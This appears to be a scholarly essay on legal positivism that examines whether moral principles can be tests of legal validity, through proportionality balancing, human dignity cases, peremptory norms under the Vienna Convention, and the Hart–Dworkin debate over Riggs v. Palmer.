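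The formula does not supply the grades. If a judge thought that calling a disabled man a cripple was only a moderate harm, the result in the *Titanic* case would change from 1 to 2 and the officer would lose. The outcome therefore depends on a judgment about how badly one person has humiliated another. Alexy accepts that judges have to argue for such grades. He claims only that balancing, like deduction, has a definite formal structure, and that deductive arguments also need premises from elsewhere.

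The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), objected that balancing turns rights into values, which can always lose to competing values. Rights then no longer settle what the state may do, so they no longer protect people reliably against government policy. He also thought there are no rational standards for the weighing, so judges do it arbitrarily or follow customary rankings without reflection. If they follow custom, they are applying conventional morality, and exclusive positivists have nothing to explain. Alexy replies that people can often justify grading a harm as light or serious. For example, he counts a requirement to print health warnings on tobacco as a light restriction on manufacturers, and a total ban on selling it as a serious one.

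German judges also refuse to balance some rights, as they did for the passengers in 2006. In October 2023, in a case about the killing of a schoolgirl in 1981, the Federal Constitutional Court considered a statute that allowed prosecutors to retry people acquitted of murder if new evidence appeared. The court held that the Basic Law's ban on trying someone twice is absolute, so judges may not weigh it against the demand for justice. Two judges dissented. In the majority's view, the constitution had already settled the moral question in favour of legal certainty, and the judges had no reason to reconsider it.

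Stavros Tsakyrakis argued in *Proportionality: An assault on human rights?* (2009) that the language of weights makes moral choices look like neutral measurement. His examples include *Otto-Preminger-Institut v Austria* (1994), in which the European Court of Human Rights let Austria seize a film that offended Catholics. The court weighed religious feelings against free expression without first asking whether a wish not to be offended should count at all. The legal theorist Kai Möller replied that judges applying the test can ask that question when they identify the legitimate aim or strike the balance. Matthias Klatt and Moritz Meister, who defend Alexy's account, added that judges don't need a common unit of value and only have to rank harms from the standpoint of the constitution. These replies weaken the objection to balancing, but they confirm that balancing usually involves moral judgment.

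Grégoire Webber, in *The Negotiable Constitution* (2009), objected that proportionality review reduces a right to a claim that any sufficiently strong interest can defeat. Nobody knows what a right protects until a court has balanced the interests. He would treat legislation as specifying a right's content, so that a justified limit helps define the right and does not infringe it. His opponents reply that treating limits as infringements forces the government to justify them. That burden mattered in South Africa, where the state lost its defence of the death penalty largely because it could not prove that executions deterred murder. If legislatures rather than judges specified the content of rights, lawyers could find more of that content in enacted texts, which would suit exclusive positivists.

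### How far courts agree about dignity

Christopher McCrudden compared the use of dignity across many courts in *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights* (2008). He found agreement on a small core: every human being has intrinsic worth, others must respect it, and the state exists for the sake of individuals. Beyond this, judges disagreed about what dignity requires. He concluded that dignity gives judges a language in which to justify their decisions, adapt international rights to local conditions and recognise new rights, but not a common principle for deciding cases.

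Later German cases show how much room the core of dignity leaves for judgment. In 2019 the Federal Constitutional Court reviewed cuts to the benefits of unemployed people who refused work. It held that the Basic Law's guarantee of a dignified minimum existence did not rule out all such cuts. Applying proportionality review, it allowed reductions of 30 per cent but not the larger ones then in force. The court had earlier relied on dignity to protect airline passengers from being killed. In February 2020 it held that dignity includes self-determination, and that people therefore have a right to end their lives and to seek help from others who are willing to give it. It struck down a criminal ban on organised assistance with suicide.

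McCrudden's finding does not refute inclusive positivism, because courts can disagree about a moral question that has a right answer. But inclusive positivism requires officials to accept a moral test, and broad agreement on the word "dignity" is weak evidence that they do. If judges agree only on the core of its meaning, they may share a moral test for clear violations, such as slavery, and use discretion elsewhere.

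### Whether balancing necessarily brings morality into law

Inclusive positivists think that a legal system may adopt moral tests. Alexy makes the stronger claim that every developed legal system must contain moral principles, because its judges have to balance them. Wang reconstructs the argument as follows:

1. A judge who decides a case implicitly claims that the decision is correct, and must therefore be able to justify it.
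2. Enacted law is sometimes vague, conflicting or silent, so it cannot justify a decision in every case.
3. In such hard cases the judge has to justify the decision by balancing moral principles.
4. The claim to correctness is part of judging, so the judge has a legal duty to do this and not merely permission.
5. Everything that a judge must apply to justify a decision belongs to the law.
6. Moral principles therefore necessarily belong to the law.

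Positivists mainly attack the fifth step. Joseph Raz pointed out that a judge must sometimes apply foreign law, for example to an accident abroad, without making it part of domestic law. Alexy replied that domestic law tells the judge to apply the foreign rule, whereas the duty to consider moral principles exists even if no enactment mentions it. Wang thinks this reply misses Raz's point, and he borrows an example from Ronald Dworkin in which a judge who calculates damages must add correctly, although no statute says so, yet arithmetic is not part of tort law.

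Wang defends a connection between law and morality differently, arguing that moral principles can help make a statement about the law true without being legal norms themselves. If a Taiwanese court has to apply German law to an accident in Berlin, German law helps determine what the defendant owes under Taiwanese law, though it remains foreign law. Moral principles might play the same role in hard cases. As Wang recognises, a positivist can reply that only enactments and rulings should determine what the law requires, because this makes the law more certain and respects democratic decisions.

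Positivists have a simpler explanation of why moral principles matter in cases about dignity. In South Africa, the constitution required judges to ask whether a limit on a right was reasonable and justifiable. Germany's Basic Law has no general clause of that kind, but German judges have applied proportionality review since the 1950s and other officials accept it. On this explanation, balancing depends on a text or a practice, and officials in another legal system could do without balancing.

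Some courts have restricted or resisted proportionality review. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the United States Supreme Court rejected interest balancing in cases about gun laws and told judges to compare modern restrictions with historical ones. In Australia's *McCloy v New South Wales* (2015), four of the seven High Court judges adopted a structured proportionality test for limits on political communication, while two others declined to use it.

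Alexy could answer that judges who compare old and new gun laws still have to decide which similarities matter, and that they cannot always do this without moral judgment. Exclusive positivists can accept this, since they think judges often reason morally when the law doesn't settle a case. To refute them, Alexy has to show that the moral principles were law before the judges used them, but he assumes this in the fifth step of his argument without proving it.

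## Peremptory norms as a limit on treaties since 1937

Constitutional courts can strike down statutes that violate human dignity, and international law sets a similar limit on treaties. Two states may agree on almost anything, but a treaty to carry out a genocide or to trade in slaves would be void. Lawyers call the norms that void such treaties peremptory norms, or *jus cogens*, Latin for "compelling law". People usually defend these norms on moral grounds, so inclusive positivists might hope that they provide a moral test of validity that binds every state.

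### From immoral contracts to forbidden treaties

Alfred Verdross, an Austrian international lawyer, argued in a 1937 article on forbidden treaties that immoral treaties were void. His argument relied on the statute of the international court in The Hague, which required judges to apply the general principles of law that civilised nations recognised. Verdross observed that all these nations refused to enforce immoral contracts, as Germany did under section 138 of its civil code. He had in mind treaties that stopped a state from performing its basic duties, for instance by forcing it to close its hospitals or to cut its police or army until it could no longer protect people. The argument was politically useful because many German-speaking lawyers wanted grounds for declaring void the peace treaties that ended the First World War.

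Verdross started from a social fact, the practice of national courts. But a judge applying his principle would have had to decide which treaties were immoral, or at least which ones states in general thought immoral.

After the Second World War, the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, took on the task of codifying the law of treaties. In *Report on the Law of Treaties*, its rapporteur, the British lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht (1953), proposed that a treaty be void if performing it would be illegal under international law and the International Court of Justice had declared it void. By illegality he meant conflict with overriding principles of international public policy, which did not all have to be settled rules. He thought a principle of international morality could be enough if it was so compelling that a court would count it among the general principles of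 law. In *Mémoire présenté par M. J. M. Yepes*, another member, Yepes (1953), discussed treaties with an "illicit object", a term French lawyers use for contracts.

Under Lauterpacht's proposal, a treaty could have been invalidated on moral grounds without any earlier rule, but only if a court ruled it invalid. An exclusive positivist could have described this as a power of the court to use moral judgment.

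### Article 53 and the acceptance of states

The International Law Commission's final draft of 1966 made a treaty void if it conflicted with a peremptory norm, "from which no derogation is permitted", but did not explain how to recognise one. Scheuner (1967), in *Conflict of Treaty Provisions with a Peremptory Norm of General International Law*, called this a new legal idea that states had not yet applied. States added a test at a conference in Vienna in 1968 and 1969 (International Law Commission, *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)*, 2022).

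The result was Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). Its first sentence makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm at the time when the parties conclude it. The second sentence defines a peremptory norm by several conditions:

- It must belong to general international law, which binds all states. A rule shared only by the states of one region does not qualify.
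- States must have "accepted and recognized" it as peremptory. The drafting committee used both verbs because the International Court's statute speaks of accepted customs but of recognised treaties and principles. It is not enough that states accept the norm as law, since they accept many laws that are not peremptory.
- The acceptance must come from "the international community of States as a whole". The committee's chair explained that a very large majority would do, so one state cannot veto a norm.
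- States must accept that the norm allows no derogation, meaning that two of them cannot set it aside even in their dealings with each other.
- They must also accept that only a later norm of the same rank can modify it.

The definition does not mention cruelty, injustice or any other moral defect. To determine whether a norm is peremptory, a lawyer has to find out what states accept, and their acceptance is a social source. One member of the Commission had already described *jus cogens* in 1966 as positive law that states create together.

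The definition makes a norm peremptory if states accept it as peremptory, and it offers no reason why they should. In 2001 Italy called this tautological. Italy thought that lawyers and courts had filled the gap by looking to conduct that threatens the survival of peoples and basic human values. But lawyers can use a definition to identify a norm even if it doesn't explain why anyone adopted the norm, just as they can use the British rule that whatever Parliament enacts is law even though it doesn't specify what Parliament should enact.

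Under Article 64, an existing treaty becomes void and terminates if it conflicts with a new peremptory norm. This provision fits a test of acceptance well, because a norm can gain acceptance over time.

### Invoking invalidity and undoing a void treaty

Under Article 65, a state that thinks a treaty is void must notify the other parties in writing, state its reasons and say what it proposes to do. They normally have at least three months to object. If nobody does, the state may go ahead. If someone objects, the parties must look for a peaceful solution, for example by negotiation or mediation. If they have not found one within twelve months, Article 66 lets any party to a dispute about Article 53 or 64 take it to the International Court of Justice, unless they all agree on arbitration. Most other disputes about a treaty's validity go only to conciliation, which is not binding.

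Lauterpacht had made a treaty's invalidity depend on a court declaring it. Under the Convention's wording, a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is already void, and the court settles any dispute about whether there is a conflict. Exclusive positivists can accept this because validity here depends on states' acceptance of the norm, which exists whether or not a judge has considered it.

Under Article 71, if a treaty was void from the start, the parties must undo, as far as possible, the effects of anything they did in reliance on the provisions that conflict with the peremptory norm, and bring their relations into line with it. If the treaty became void later, they no longer have to perform it, but rights and situations it had already created survive unless keeping them would itself violate the new norm.

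A treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm when it is concluded is void as a whole. At the Vienna conference, Finland proposed keeping the provisions that did not conflict with the norm, and its delegate Erik Castrén argued that the Commission's solution was impractical. According to *The Invalidity of International Treaties*, the conference rejected the amendment by 66 votes to 30, with nine abstentions, because most delegates wanted to stress how serious such a conflict is.

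### The Commission's 2022 conclusions

The Commission returned to the subject in 2015, with the South African lawyer Dire Tladi as rapporteur, and in 2022 adopted 23 conclusions as non-binding guidance on how to identify peremptory norms and on their legal consequences. The conclusions repeat the definition in Article 53 almost word for word, but the second adds that peremptory norms "reflect and protect fundamental values of the international community". The Commission traced this idea to 1951, when the International Court of Justice described genocide as contrary to moral law and shocking to the conscience of mankind.

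In its commentary, the Commission ruled out a moral condition, which an inclusive positivist might otherwise read into the second conclusion. Fundamental values help to explain why a norm is peremptory, and evidence that a norm protects them may support a finding that it is peremptory. Such evidence cannot replace proof that states accept the norm as peremptory, and it is not needed where that proof exists. The Commission also declined to list the values and expected them to change over time.

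To identify a peremptory norm, one first shows that it belongs to general international law, usually as custom. One then shows that a very large majority of states, from different regions, legal systems and cultures, accept that it allows no derogation. The evidence can include public statements, government legal opinions, constitutions, statutes, court decisions, treaties and United Nations resolutions. The views of other bodies, such as campaigning organisations, only provide context.

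Judges reasoned in this way in two cases that the Commission cites. In 2012, in a dispute between Belgium and Senegal, the International Court of Justice held that the ban on torture was peremptory. It relied on widely ratified treaties, the domestic law of almost all states and the regular denunciation of torture in national and international forums. In *Buell v. Mitchell* (2001), an American appeals court held that international law contained no peremptory ban on the death penalty, noting that only 61 countries, about 32 per cent, had completely abolished it. The American judges could decide this without asking whether execution was cruel or whether the state could justify it, as South Africa's Constitutional Court had to do in 1995.

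Haque (2022) disagrees with the Commission about what matters in these norms, arguing that their moral function explains their characteristics, consequences and content better than the ban on derogation does. He may be right about why states treat slavery differently from fishing quotas, but it would not follow that a lawyer has to reason morally to identify the norms that states have singled out.

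### The list of peremptory norms and the objections to it

The Commission annexed a list of eight peremptory norms, which it described as incomplete. Six are prohibitions of aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, racial discrimination and apartheid, slavery, and torture. The others are the basic rules of humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, and the right of peoples to self-determination.

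The list contains only norms that the Commission had called peremptory in its earlier work. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, published in Völkerrechtsblog, objects that the Commission listed eight norms without presenting the evidence its own method required, that states accept each norm as peremptory. Bulgaria thought the list needed further analysis, according to a United Nations record of the 2022 debate in the General Assembly's legal committee. Many other states asked for clarification of the conclusions, according to a United Nations press account.

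The General Assembly could not agree on a response, and in December 2022 it postponed the matter to the following year. The International Law Commission's history of the project, *Peremptory norms of general international law (Jus cogens)*, was updated in March 2026 and records no later decision.

Critics of the method object to missing evidence about states, not to the moral merit of the eight norms. Someone can believe that torture is always wrong and still complain that the Commission had not shown the prohibition to be peremptory. These critics therefore assume that the test for a peremptory norm is social.

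### How rarely the test has decided a treaty's fate

The Commission acknowledged that states and courts have rarely relied on Article 53 to invalidate a treaty, and that some scholars wonder whether it still matters. In most of the practice it found, states were commenting on treaties to which they were not parties. In 1963 the Netherlands cited the Munich Agreement of 1938, which handed part of Czechoslovakia to Germany, as one of the few examples of a treaty contrary to international public order. In 1979 the US State Department's legal adviser wrote that the Soviet Union's treaty with Afghanistan would be void if it really supported the Soviet intervention there. Australia conceded in 1992 that its treaty with Indonesia on the seabed off East Timor would be invalid if it conflicted with the right of self-determination, but denied that it did. The International Court of Justice did not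 decide the question because Indonesia was not a party to the case.

In 2004 the Special Court for Sierra Leone ruled on a challenge by Charles Taylor, Liberia's former president, to a provision of its statute that denied immunity to officials. The court applied the provision because it did not conflict with any peremptory norm.

The Commission's explanation is that states seldom make treaties of the forbidden kind. Judges also avoid the conflict by interpretation, as the Commission recommends where the text allows. In 2016 the European Union's Court of Justice interpreted a trade agreement with Morocco as not covering Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco largely controls and whose people have a right to self-determination. In October 2024 the same court ruled on later agreements that did extend to the territory. It upheld the annulment of the EU's decisions to conclude them because the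 people of Western Sahara had not consented, without needing to declare the agreements void under Article 53.

### Aloeboetoe v. Suriname

The Commission gives only one example of judges calling a particular agreement void for conflict with a peremptory norm, and it comes from a case about compensation. At the end of 1987, soldiers in Suriname seized and killed seven men of the Saramaka, a people descended from Africans who escaped slavery under the Dutch. Suriname accepted responsibility in 1991, and in 1993 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had to decide who counted as the victims' heirs, among other questions. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which had brought the case, wanted the court to apply Saramaka custom, while Suriname wanted it to apply Surinamese civil law.

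The Inter-American Commission pointed out that the Saramaka had governed themselves under a treaty with the Dutch since 19 September 1762. But the treaty also obliged them to capture escaped slaves and return them to the governor, who would pay 10 to 50 florins for each, depending on the distance. It also allowed them to sell other prisoners to the Dutch as slaves. The court held that it did not have to decide whether the agreement was an international treaty. Even if it was, it would now be void because it contradicted *jus cogens superveniens*, a peremptory norm that emerged after the parties made the treaty.

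This remark did not decide the case. The Inter-American Commission claimed autonomy for the Saramaka only under Suriname's domestic law, and the court found a practical reason to consider their customs. The Saramaka did not know Surinamese family law and did not take family disputes to the state's courts, and the state gave them no means of registering births, marriages and deaths.

The court also treated the whole agreement as void without asking whether the promise of self-government could survive without the slave clauses. The 2022 conclusions allow the rest of a treaty to survive a conflict with a later norm if the offending clauses are separable, were not essential to the parties' consent, and the rest would not be unjust to perform. The Dutch may well have considered the return of slaves essential. But without that inquiry, the descendants of escaped slaves stood to lose a guarantee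 of their autonomy because of terms that served slave owners.

### A moral rule with a non-moral test

Enslaving people was as wrong in 1762 as in 1993. If moral wrongness alone made a treaty void, the Saramaka agreement would have been void from the start. By calling the norm a later one, the court implied that the agreement became void only when the law changed. An exclusive positivist can easily explain this as a change in what states accepted. Article 53 also allows for change in the other direction. If nearly all states came to accept a new norm of the same rank that permitted torture, it would replace the present ban, though torture would be no less wrong.

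Inclusive positivists can reply that states in 1762 had not adopted a moral test, and they can accept that Article 53 contains none either. But then they cannot use peremptory norms to illustrate their view, because a rule can have moral content, and its makers can have had moral motives, without its validity depending on morality.

Exclusive positivists have more to explain when lawyers apply a peremptory norm than when they identify one, because the sources thesis covers the content of law as well as its existence. In 1984 states defined torture partly by the severity of the pain, and a judge may need moral judgment to decide whether a method of interrogation causes severe enough pain. The Commission's conclusions deal only with identifying peremptory norms, not with their content.

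International judges do not always apply the social test either. In 1998 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia linked the peremptory rank of the ban on torture to the importance of the values the ban protects. In 2003 the Inter-American Court held that equality before the law was peremptory because the whole structure of public order rests on it. In July 2024 the International Court of Justice declared self-determination peremptory in cases of foreign occupation, without reviewing the opinions of states, which it had done for torture. A year later a narrow majority of the Inter-American Court gave the same rank to a ban on conduct that could irreversibly damage the ecosystem on which life depends. The majority argued largely from what the protection of life and other rights requires, although the Commission had warned that a norm's importance is not enough to make it peremptory.

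These opinions are better evidence for inclusive positivism than Article 53 is. If states came to treat such arguments as sufficient, international law could acquire a moral test of validity through a change in the practice of officials, as inclusive positivists describe. So far, the test that states wrote at Vienna depends on whether states themselves accept the norm.

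## Hart, Dworkin and the origins of soft positivism, 1961–1994

Hart thought that a national legal system rests on what its officials accept, and he put no limit on what they may accept. In *The Concept of Law* he remarked that in some countries, including the United States, the ultimate criteria of legal validity explicitly include principles of justice or other moral values. Adams points out that an earlier passage in the book, on constitutional limits to legislation, already left room for such criteria. In a 1958 lecture, Hart had attributed a similar view to Jeremy Bentham. He thought Bentham would not have denied that moral principles like those in the Fifth Amendment could limit a legislature's legal powers.

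In the chapter *Laws and Morals*, Hart defined positivism as the view that it is "in no sense a necessary truth" that laws satisfy the demands of morality. A constitution that forbids unjust statutes is consistent with this view, because its makers could have left the prohibition out. Hart also wanted people to be able to say that a rule is law but too iniquitous to obey, because he thought this would help them see their moral choices more clearly. Moral clauses leave plenty of occasions to say this, because each clause invalidates only rules that commit the wrongs it covers, and many legal systems have no such clause.

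But Hart also held that general words have a core of settled meaning and a surrounding area in which competent speakers disagree. In that area, he thought, the law does not settle the answer and judges must use their discretion. He added that morality does not always give a clear answer either, so judges often have to choose between moral values. He did not explain whether a judge who applies a moral clause to a new kind of punishment is following a criterion of validity or making such a choice.

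### The murder of Francis Palmer

Ronald Dworkin, then a young American law professor, attacked Hart's theory in a 1967 article. His main example was the New York case *Riggs v. Palmer*. According to the judgment, as reproduced by the New York Courts, a farmer named Francis Palmer made a will in 1880 that left small sums to his two daughters and nearly everything else to his grandson Elmer, who lived with him. In 1882 Palmer showed signs of wanting to change the will, and Elmer, who was sixteen, poisoned him. A jury convicted Elmer of murder, and the daughters sued to stop him from inheriting.

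The murdered man's daughters lost twice before New York's highest court ruled for them in *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889). Judge Robert Earl admitted that the statutes on wills, read literally, gave the property to the murderer. But he argued that the legislators could never have intended such a result. He also argued that general maxims of the common law control the effect of all statutes and contracts, among them that no one may "take advantage of his own wrong" or acquire property by crime. He said that these maxims needed no statute to give them force.

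Judge John Clinton Gray dissented. He said that he would gladly have followed his conscience, but that the legislature had laid down exactly how people could make, alter and revoke wills, and Palmer had not revoked his. French law expressly disinherited murderers, and New York's did not. Earl inferred that New York's legislators had thought the common-law maxims sufficient, while Gray inferred that they had given courts no power to act. Gray also thought that taking the inheritance away would add to the punishment that the criminal law had already fixed.

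### Dworkin's argument from principles

In *The Model of Rules* (1967), Dworkin took positivists to hold that officials identify law by its pedigree, or how it was adopted, and not by its content. On this view, a judge has discretion when no rule with the right pedigree covers a case. Dworkin argued against both claims.

Dworkin began with the distinction between rules and principles, which Alexy later adapted for his account of balancing. If a statute requires three witnesses for a will, a will with two is invalid, and there is nothing to weigh. The principle that no one may profit from his own wrong does not always decide the outcome. A man who breaks his contract to take a better job must pay damages, but he may keep the higher salary, and someone who trespasses for long enough can acquire a right of way. The principle gives judges a reason for a decision, and other reasons can outweigh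 it, so a fuller statement of the principle would not list these cases as exceptions.

Dworkin then argued that principles bind judges. He used the example of a sergeant choosing men for a patrol to distinguish two senses of "discretion". If a lieutenant tells the sergeant to take his five most experienced men, the sergeant has to use judgment, but he can get the answer wrong. If the lieutenant tells him to take any five men, no standard from the lieutenant controls the choice. Dworkin thought positivists needed the second sense, since a judge who merely has to use judgment may still be applying law. If Earl had ignored the principle, lawyers would have said he made a mistake, which suggests that he was in the position of the sergeant given the first order. Dworkin also argued that judges sometimes rely on principles to change established rules, so if they were free to disregard the principles,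 the rules would not bind them either.

Finally, Dworkin argued that although a lawyer could cite earlier cases in support of the maxim that Earl used, no formula determines how much support makes a principle law. In his view, such principles are law because lawyers and the public have come to see them as appropriate over time, not because a legislature or court created them by a particular decision. If their force depends on their content, a rule of recognition that tests only pedigree cannot identify them. If officials adopted a rule that listed every principle in force, the list would change whenever opinions about the principles changed, so the rule would no longer be a test for law.

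*Riggs* supports the last step less well than the others. Earl also relied on the legislators' intention and on an 1886 case in which the United States Supreme Court refused to let a murderer collect his victim's life insurance. A positivist can therefore trace part of the reasoning to social sources. Raz replied in 1972 that judges can turn a principle into law by regularly relying on it, just as other customs form through regular practice.

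The later history of the case is also hard to reconcile with Dworkin's account. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer*, most American courts at first rejected the decision because they thought Earl's court had taken over the legislature's work. If the principle already bound judges everywhere by virtue of its content, most of them did not recognize it. The society also reports that William Meyer, who published a book on the case in 2024, believes the judges were outraged that Elmer would serve only about four years and still collect the estate. The Supreme Court's 1886 decision and the eventual wide acceptance of *Riggs* are easier to explain as the growth of a legal custom.

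### The first replies

Raz and his followers accepted that moral principles can bind judges but denied that this makes them part of the law, just as judges can be bound to apply foreign law without its becoming part of their own legal system. Other positivists conceded that some moral principles are law because of their content, but argued that Hart's theory had never excluded this.

Philip Soper argued in *Legal Theory and the Obligation of a Judge* (1977) that officials could adopt a rule of recognition directing judges to settle disputes as justice requires. Such a rule would still be a social practice, though judges could apply it only by reasoning about justice. In *Principles, Positivism, and Legal Theory*, also published in 1977, David Lyons argued that positivists had no reason to accept the restriction to pedigree, because their claim that law need not meet moral standards allowed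 a constitution to impose some.

Jules Coleman gave the position its standard form. In *Negative and Positive Positivism* (1982), he asked how much a positivist must assert to separate law from morality. He answered that there is at least one conceivable legal system whose rule of recognition does not make moral truth a condition for anything to be law. One imaginary legal system satisfies this, whatever real constitutions contain. Coleman called this view negative positivism. It excludes the claim, made by natural lawyers and Dworkin, that every legal system has moral tests for law, but it is too weak to explain what law is.

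In Coleman's positive account, law rests on a convention among officials. He rejected the view that law is limited to what people can establish by plain, uncontroversial facts, and he thought Dworkin had refuted only that view. Under the incorporation thesis, if officials share a practice of treating fairness as a condition of valid law, that practice is a social fact and fairness is a legal test.

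The encyclopedia article *Anglo-American Legal Positivism Since H. L. A. Hart* explains this reply by distinguishing the grounds of law from the grounds of those grounds. The grounds of law are the tests a norm must pass to be law in a given country, such as enactment by Parliament or respect for equality. The grounds of those grounds are whatever makes these the country's tests. Coleman allowed moral tests among the grounds of law but insisted that social facts determine what those grounds are.

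He also argued that Dworkin could not mean that moral merit alone makes a principle law, because then all of morality would be law in every country. He concluded that some fact about a country's institutions must determine which principles are law there, and that positivism allows that fact to be agreement among officials. Dworkin answered in *Law's Empire* (1986) that a country's legal principles are found by interpretation, that is, by asking which principles best justify its past legal decisions. That is a moral question, so Dworkin placed morality at both of the encyclopedia article's levels.

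### Hart's postscript

Hart worked for years on a reply to Dworkin, in which he also rejected Raz's position, but died in 1992 without finishing it. Penelope Bulloch and Raz edited the text for the second edition of *The Concept of Law*, published in 1994.

Hart called himself a soft positivist. He denied that the rule of recognition had ever been a test of pedigree alone. He held that officials can include tests of content in it, and again gave the United States as his example. Coleman wrote in a 1998 article that Hart had embraced the form of positivism Coleman had been developing since 1982.

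Hart had a reservation about soft positivism that some of his followers regretted. Dworkin had asked whether moral judgments have "objective standing", meaning whether some are true regardless of what anyone believes. Hart saw that soft positivism depends on the answer. If there are moral facts, a clause that forbids cruelty can make them a test of existing law, and a judge can discover that a punishment fails the test. If there are none, the clause can only tell courts to make law according to their best moral judgment. Hart thought that a general theory of law should not take sides on such a controversial philosophical question, so he left open whether moral clauses make morality a test of law or only direct judges to make law. He added that the difference hardly affects a judge's duty, which in either case is to make the best moral judgment he can.

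Exclusive positivists give the second reading of moral clauses without relying on any doubt about moral facts, so Hart, in making his reservation, concedes that they may be right about the practical effect of every moral clause. The Spanish legal philosopher Moreso (2021), in *Does Hart's Postscript Provide a Plausible Path to Inclusive Legal Positivism?*, argues that Hart ends up as an exclusive positivist whether or not moral facts exist. If they do not, this follows from what Hart wrote. If they do, Hart has a different problem. He denied that having a legal duty implies having an objective reason to act, but an objectively valid moral standard seems to provide such a reason. It is therefore hard to see how the standard could keep its moral character and also be a legal standard in his sense. Moreso had once tried to defend Hart's position and says he changed his mind.

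Coleman's version does not depend on Hart's agnosticism about whether moral judgments are objective, because he claimed only that officials can adopt a moral test if there is something for it to refer to. But inclusive positivists who say that the United States or Canada has such a test need moral facts of some kind. Matthew Kramer accepted this and defended the objectivity of ethics at length. For someone who thinks that moral judgments only express attitudes, inclusive positivism may be coherent but true of no legal system.

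### Waluchow and the Canadian Charter

Wilfrid Waluchow, a Canadian philosopher, published the first book-length defence, *Inclusive Legal Positivism*, in the same year as Hart's postscript. Canada had adopted a Charter of Rights and Freedoms in 1982. Section 7 forbids the state to deprive anyone of life, liberty or security of the person except in accordance with "the principles of fundamental justice". The Constitution Act, 1982 declares that any law inconsistent with the constitution is "of no force or effect" to the extent of the inconsistency.

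Waluchow argued that Canadians who challenge a statute under the Charter are disputing its validity, and that they often have to use moral arguments to do so. The courts treated Charter challenges as disputes about validity from the beginning. In 1982 police charged a Calgary shop, Big M Drug Mart, with selling goods on a Sunday. Three years later the Supreme Court held that the Lord's Day Act violated freedom of religion because its purpose was to make people observe the Christian Sabbath. The company went free because, the judges reasoned, nobody can be guilty of an offence under an unconstitutional law, and they did not describe their decision as a repeal of the Act.

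Also in 1985, the court considered a British Columbia statute that imposed at least seven days in jail for driving with a suspended licence, even if the driver did not know of the suspension. The judges held that a law which can imprison people who have done nothing really wrong offends the principles of fundamental justice. This looks like a moral test of validity, but the court added that judges should look for these principles in the basic tenets of the legal system. An exclusive positivist can say that centuries of criminal cases had already made the ban on imprisoning the innocent part of Canadian law, and that the judges extended it to this statute.

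In *A Common Law Theory of Judicial Review* (2007), Waluchow argued that judges should apply the community's own constitutional morality, the moral commitments that its laws and practices express. These commitments are partly a matter of social fact, which brings his test closer to one that exclusive positivists can accept. But Waluchow thought a majority could be wrong about its own commitments, so judges would still need moral reasoning to work out what those commitments require.

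In *The Origins of Inclusive Legal Positivism* (2021), Waluchow still accepted Coleman's argument that a convention among officials can include moral tests. He rejected Raz's argument that such tests would defeat law's claim to authority.

### Kramer on moral principles in hard cases

In Waluchow's Charter cases, morality is a test that enacted law must pass. In *Where Law and Morality Meet* (2004), Kramer argued that a principle can also be law because it is morally correct, but only in hard cases. He saw no reason to deny that correct moral principles are part of a country's law if its judges always apply them to disputes that no statute or precedent covers, and criticise colleagues who do otherwise.

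The restriction to hard cases lets people rely on enacted law. If moral correctness could override every statute, they would have to decide whether a statute was right before relying on it.

*Riggs*, the case from which the debate began, does not fit Kramer's model neatly. The statutes on wills covered the claim, and Earl admitted that, read literally, they gave Elmer the property. The maxim therefore defeated a statutory right rather than filling a gap. To describe *Riggs* in Kramer's terms, one has to say that the case was hard because the legislature had not foreseen it, but Gray would have denied that this made the statutes unclear.

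### The objection from certainty

Hart had introduced the rule of recognition partly to explain how people resolve uncertainty about what the rules are. In a community with only customary duties, people who disagree about the rules have no agreed way to settle the question. A shared test, such as inscription on a public monument or enactment by a parliament, gives them one. Dworkin objected that a moral test defeats this purpose, because people who cannot agree whether a punishment is cruel will not agree whether the statute that imposes it is law.

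Hart replied in the postscript that the rule of recognition was never meant to remove all uncertainty. He thought some uncertainty was tolerable, and often welcome, because it lets a court decide an unforeseen case in light of its facts. Ordinary legal rules also leave some uncertainty. People dispute what counts as "reasonable care", for example, without concluding that the law of negligence does not exist.

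In his reply, Coleman distinguishes between two things a rule of recognition might do, which are to state the conditions that make a norm law and to give people a way to identify which norms are law. The rule "only fair procedures are valid" does the first even if it does the second badly. The encyclopedia article adds that morality guides conduct outside the law even though it is controversial, so controversy alone cannot stop it from guiding conduct inside the law.

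These replies refute the claim that a rule of recognition must yield certain answers. A moral test still creates some uncertainty, and how much depends on how many norms it puts in doubt. Americans can identify almost all their tax law and traffic law without considering whether any of it is cruel. If every rule were open to serious moral challenge, the rule of recognition would no longer reduce uncertainty about what the law is, which is why Hart introduced it. Scott Shapiro later argued that even a limited moral test cannot guide the people who apply it.

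### The objection from disagreement among officials

Dworkin's other objection concerns the shared practice on which the rule of recognition rests. In 1972 he gave the example of a congregation whose men all take off their hats in church but disagree about whether baby boys must be bareheaded too. They share a practice for men but not for babies. Judges who disagree about which punishments are cruel seem to be in the same position. Dworkin thought they cannot share a practice of rejecting cruel punishments if they do not reject the same ones.

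Coleman answered that people can share a criterion and disagree about whether something satisfies it. Two partners may agree to hire only intelligent people and then argue about whether a particular applicant is intelligent. Without that agreement, they would not be discussing the same thing. In the same way, judges can agree that cruel punishments are invalid and disagree about whether ear-cropping is cruel. Dworkin replied that any disagreement about applying a rule can be restated as a disagreement about what the rule is. The encyclopedia article rejects this reply for equating a rule with the list of its applications, since people understand rules without knowing every case that will fall under them.

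The hiring example works only if the partners mean roughly the same thing by "intelligent". If one means high examination marks and the other means good judgment, they are using the same word for different criteria. The same may be true of judges, if some take "cruel" to refer to conventional morality and others to critical morality. Coleman's answer shows that judges can disagree about cruelty and still share a moral test, but it does not establish that the judges of a particular country share one.

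Dworkin put the objection differently in *Law's Empire*. He argued that judges disagree about the criteria for law, not only about how to apply them. Earl and Gray agreed about what Elmer had done and how the statutes were worded, and they probably agreed that he deserved nothing. They disagreed about whether a common-law maxim or the presumed intention of legislators can prevail over the plain words of a statute. Dworkin asked what the two judges were arguing about if law depends on criteria that officials share.

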